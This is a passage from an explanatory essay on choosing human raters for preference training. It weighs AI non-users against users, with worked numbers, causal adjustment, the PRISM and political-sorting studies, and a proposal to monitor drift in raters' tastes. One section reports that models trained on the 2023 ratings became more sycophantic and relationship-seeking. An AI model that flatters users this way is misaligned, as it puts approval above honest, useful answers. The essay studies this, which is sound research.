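In the invented example, a developer who fits the formula to users and age-weighted non-users gets g = 0.20 and d = −0.61. Setting x to 0 then predicts that 55% of users would have chosen A, which is the non-users' figure. This is wrong because the fit attributes the whole difference between the groups to exposure, while the trial's estimate of exposure's effect is only about −0.2. Subtracting that estimate from the users' present gap gives −0.20, which corresponds to the correct figure of 45%.

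Once the developer has an estimate from the trial, it can use that estimate to correct ratings from ordinary users, and it needs no non-users in the training data. Non-users would be more useful as participants in the trial.

Another approach lets the reward depend on a hidden trait of each rater, which the model infers from that person's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) builds a Bradley-Terry model that does this. Such a model could separate raters who like formatted answers from those who don't, without data on their AI use. But it couldn't distinguish a rater who had always liked formatting from one who came to like it by using a chatbot.

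### Where the adjustment fails

Without a trial, the adjustment works only if the developer measures exposure correctly, the data have enough overlap, and users and non-users do not differ in any unmeasured way that affects their choices. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out closely related conditions for preference data in general. They compare the question and the two answers to a medical treatment, and the rater's choice to its outcome.

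Errors in measuring exposure make the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 48% of the people classed as non-users are really users, as in the earlier screening example, and share other users' tastes. The age-weighted group would then choose A only 47.8% of the time, and the developer would pick B. B happens to be the right choice, but the developer would reach it only because the misclassified users partly cancel out the difference between true non-users and users. With another pair of answers, the same error could hide a real effect of exposure.

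Setting x to 0 also leaves any effect of ambient exposure in place. A single number for exposure doesn't capture what people use AI for, which mattered a great deal in the month-long ChatGPT trial.

Overlap fails when some kinds of people hardly appear among the non-users. If almost every programmer uses AI, the formula relies on the assumption that exposure changes programmers' tastes in the same way as everyone else's. Overlap can also fail for questions when raters write their own. Users might ask about code while non-users ask about recipes, leaving hardly any judgements of code from non-users in the data.

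Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar situation with a well-known dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and each group had written a different kind of question. They trained three types of reward model and tested how well each predicted one group's judgments of the other group's questions, using artificial labels as the right answers. When the training data contained no such cases, all three models were right just under 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding some of these cases helped all three. A developer could avoid the problem by giving users and non-users the same questions, assigned at random.

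Some combinations of features can also be too rare in the answers to separate the features' effects. In another of their experiments, more truthful answers also tended to follow instructions better, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two qualities. The reward model was right 67.8% of the time on new answers of the same kind, but only 59.7% when the qualities conflicted. If answers with headings are nearly always longer, a developer will have similar trouble telling whether exposure has made people fonder of headings or of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length-controlled AlpacaEval never checks whether each model has produced enough short and long answers for the length correction to work.

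Unmeasured differences are the most serious problem, because a developer can't see them in the data. In the example, a difference of just over 5 points would have been enough to make the age-weighted non-users pick the wrong winner, and the actual difference was 10. Asking raters about their attitudes to AI would help, but adjusting for the answers carries the same risk as weighting by trust.

### How the choice of raters affects other people

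Changing the raters can change which model wins and who is happy with it. In the 2023 PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues tested this by finding which of 21 models small groups of participants rated highest on average, then measuring how much everyone else liked each group's favorite.

The researchers compared seven ways of choosing the group, separately for the US and the UK. In four, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the census. In the other three, they drew 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. They repeated each draw many times because a single group might pick a good model by luck.

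Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to leave the people outside it worse off. A group of American men, for example, did worse for the country than a representative group of the same size. The representative group was at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

A developer who checked only the overall rating could miss this. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to do slightly better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

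The over-45 groups are the closest to a sample of non-users. At Pew's rates, about 62% of American non-users are 50 or over, so recruiting non-users without weighting would give older people much of the say.

Ideally, the researchers would have trained a new model on each group's ratings, but they considered this beyond the scope of the paper, so the groups could only choose among existing models. Participants also wrote their own questions, so if a group picked a different model, the experiment can't show whether it had different tastes or talked about different things.

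Nobody has published the same analysis for exposure, although the data would allow it. A researcher could have groups of 100 from the study's roughly 240 non-users choose a model, measure how well it suited the roughly 105 daily users, and then reverse the roles. This would need no new raters and no training. The results would be noisy, though, because the top ten models came out nearly even when Kirk and colleagues ranked them using random sets of 100 people.

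Whoever chooses the model, many people will be disappointed. The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. With four models to choose from, it would have won about 25% by chance.

### What the 2023 ratings rewarded

The PRISM ratings also give some idea of what less exposed raters like, because only 7% of participants used a language model every day in 2023. Kirk and colleagues checked which features of an opening answer were associated with a higher score out of 100.

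| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Each extra 100 characters | +2.7 |
| Contains a numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Contains line breaks | −10.8 |
| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
| Refuses the request | −9.0 |

A list normally has line breaks, so the second and third rows together show that a bulleted answer would have scored about 3.6 points lower than an unbroken paragraph of the same length. This fits the idea that people acquired a taste for formatting later, as chatbots spread, but the support is weak because the answers were too short to need much formatting. The features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and the analysis didn't separate users from non-users or adjust for which model wrote the answer.

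Raters' low exposure to AI assistants did not prevent models from learning to flatter. In *PRISM-X*, the two models trained on the 2023 ratings scored 0.50 points higher on GPT-5.4's ten-point scale for sycophancy than the models without that training, and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. They also scored 0.46 higher for specific, tailored content.

These are averages on a coarse scale, but they can be roughly converted into rating points. After adjustment for length, people in 2025 rated a conversation 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each point of sycophancy, 1.11 higher for relationship-seeking and 4.88 higher for specificity. The training therefore added about 1.1 points through sycophancy, 0.7 through relationship-seeking and 2.2 through specificity. People rewarded the models mostly for being more useful, but the models also became more sycophantic.

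This is what one would expect if people enjoy agreement and warmth whether or not they have used a chatbot before. *PRISM-X* describes a cycle that can occur without anyone's taste changing. Preference data records what raters approve of, training amplifies it, and the habits it displaces become rarer in the answers that later raters see. New raters can't interrupt this cycle if they approve of the same things.

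The study can't show whether less exposed raters cause less sycophancy than heavy users do, because nobody trained a matching model on ratings from 2025. Most of the 2023 raters had also used a language model before. Meta had already preference-trained the Llama model, so the 2023 ratings only added to whatever tendencies it already had. The study does show that going back to raters from a less exposed period isn't enough by itself to prevent sycophancy. A developer worried about sycophancy would do better to penalise it directly, or to collect ratings after weeks of use.

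### Other traits of the raters

A model can also pick up its raters' views on matters they never judged. In September 2026, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models, one on feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on feedback from the reverse. The raters were synthetic, with preferences drawn from Pew surveys.

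The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The copies gave different answers to 12% of the questions in one family of models, 21% in another and 41% in a third. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. In the most responsive family, the copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions after the researchers removed the questions' whole subject area, such as economic policy, from the training data.

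Training an assistant on non-users' preferences is unlikely to make it favour either party, because Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at about the same rate. Non-users' attitudes to AI are more likely to bias it. They trust AI less than users do and expect more harm from it, so a model trained only on their choices might become warier about technology in general, even if the developer had asked them only about tone and layout.

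The effect would probably be much smaller than in this experiment, which Törnberg and colleagues designed as a stress test. All synthetic raters from the same party ranked the answers alike, whereas the preferences of real users and non-users overlap heavily, as in the invented example (40% and 60%). Milder training on the same audiences produced disagreement on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement may be random variation between training runs, though that wouldn't explain its consistent direction.

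Disagreement fell as the researchers replaced more of each copy's own audience with raters drawn from the whole population. It was 31.9% with separate audiences, 21.3% when a quarter of the feedback came from the common pool, 16.9% at half, 10.0% at three-quarters and 3.8% when all of it did. They ran this test only once per setting, on one small model. They also point out that someone still has to decide whose preferences make up the pool.

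### How much of the data non-users should supply

Training only on non-users' ratings makes sense for an assistant aimed at non-users, but it's the worst option for any other purpose. It can pick the wrong winner, as the example showed, and it loses what frequent users have learned about invented quotations and empty phrases. A developer recruiting on Prolific would also soon run out of new non-users.

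Making low-exposure raters one group among several is safer, provided that the developer records which group each rater belongs to. If the developer pools equal numbers of users and non-users from the example and ignores their exposure, 50% choose A and the reward model scores the answers equally, even though each group has a clear favorite. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows the same failure in a simulation, where a model that assumes a single rater is trained on two raters with opposed preferences and matches neither.

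Mixing two users with every age-weighted non-user would produce the 45% that the trial implies, but a developer would need the trial to know this, and the right mix would be different for another pair of answers. It could range from only non-users, for a feature where exposure explained the whole gap, to only users, where exposure explained none of it. Non-users are therefore more useful as a separate comparison group than as part of an average.

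The most promising use of low-exposure raters is to collect a small set of judgements that no assistant trains on. Each year, the developer would ask both users and newly recruited low-exposure raters to compare the same few hundred pairs of answers. A widening gap between the groups would suggest that users' tastes may be drifting.

Detecting a 5-point change in the gap from one year to the next would take about 3,120 independent comparisons from each group each year, twice as many as detecting a 5-point gap in a single year. At ten comparisons per person, that means at least 312 non-users. To find them, the developer would have to screen about 14,900 people like those in the PRISM-X panel, but only about 610 American adults recruited at random, since about half of them are non-users.

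The warning could be false, because the gap could also widen if a growing share of the remaining non-users objected to AI. Recording why raters don't use AI would make this easier to spot. The developer could also train a reward model on the 2023 PRISM ratings, never update it, and use it to score each new assistant. Falling scores would show that assistants were moving away from what people liked in 2023, though people might now have good reasons to prefer something else.

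Mistakes matter much less here than in training, because a false alarm leads the developer to run an unnecessary trial, whereas a biased training set changes every answer the assistant gives.

### Non-users as future users

Non-users might deserve a say even if exposure had no effect on taste. Many of them will become users, and about a fifth of American non-users say they are at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If a developer listens only to its existing customers, early users set the style for later ones. Some people may be staying away because they dislike that style, and the developer can't learn this from customers' ratings.

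Coyne distinguishes three reasons for taking raters' judgements seriously. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about something, or have some authority to decide how the system behaves. The argument about future users appeals to authority, which on Coyne's account depends on who the raters are rather than how good their judgement is. Raters gain this authority by being a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer probably also has to agree to be bound by their judgements.

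This supports including non-users, but not recruiting *only* non-users, because a panel without users is no more representative than one without non-users. In the invented example, a sample of all American adults would choose A 50.2% of the time, nearly a tie. If the developer counted only current users and the non-users who expect to start, A's share would be about 44% and B would win, assuming those non-users have the same tastes as the rest.

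The claim also weakens as newcomers gain experience. The trial of friendly and cold assistants suggested that a style users like on the first day may lose much of its advantage within a month. The 40% of non-users who say they are not at all likely to start have a stronger claim to influence AI search summaries, which many of them read, than a chatbot they don't plan to open.

Coyne recommends splitting the judgement into parts and choosing raters separately for each. People with relevant expertise could judge whether an answer is accurate, and a representative sample that includes non-users could judge its tone and layout. This would give non-users a say on matters where their views count as much as anyone's, without asking them to catch errors that experienced users are more likely to notice.

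A developer could also vary the style by user, setting x in the exposure-adjusted reward model to each person's own level of use so that beginners got the answers beginners like. How well this would work probably depends on the model. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models to take account of a user's stated party, one changed its answer on 19% to 24% of questions depending on the party, and another on only 3% to 4%. But heavy users would still get the style that heavy use had taught them to like, so the feedback loop would continue for them.
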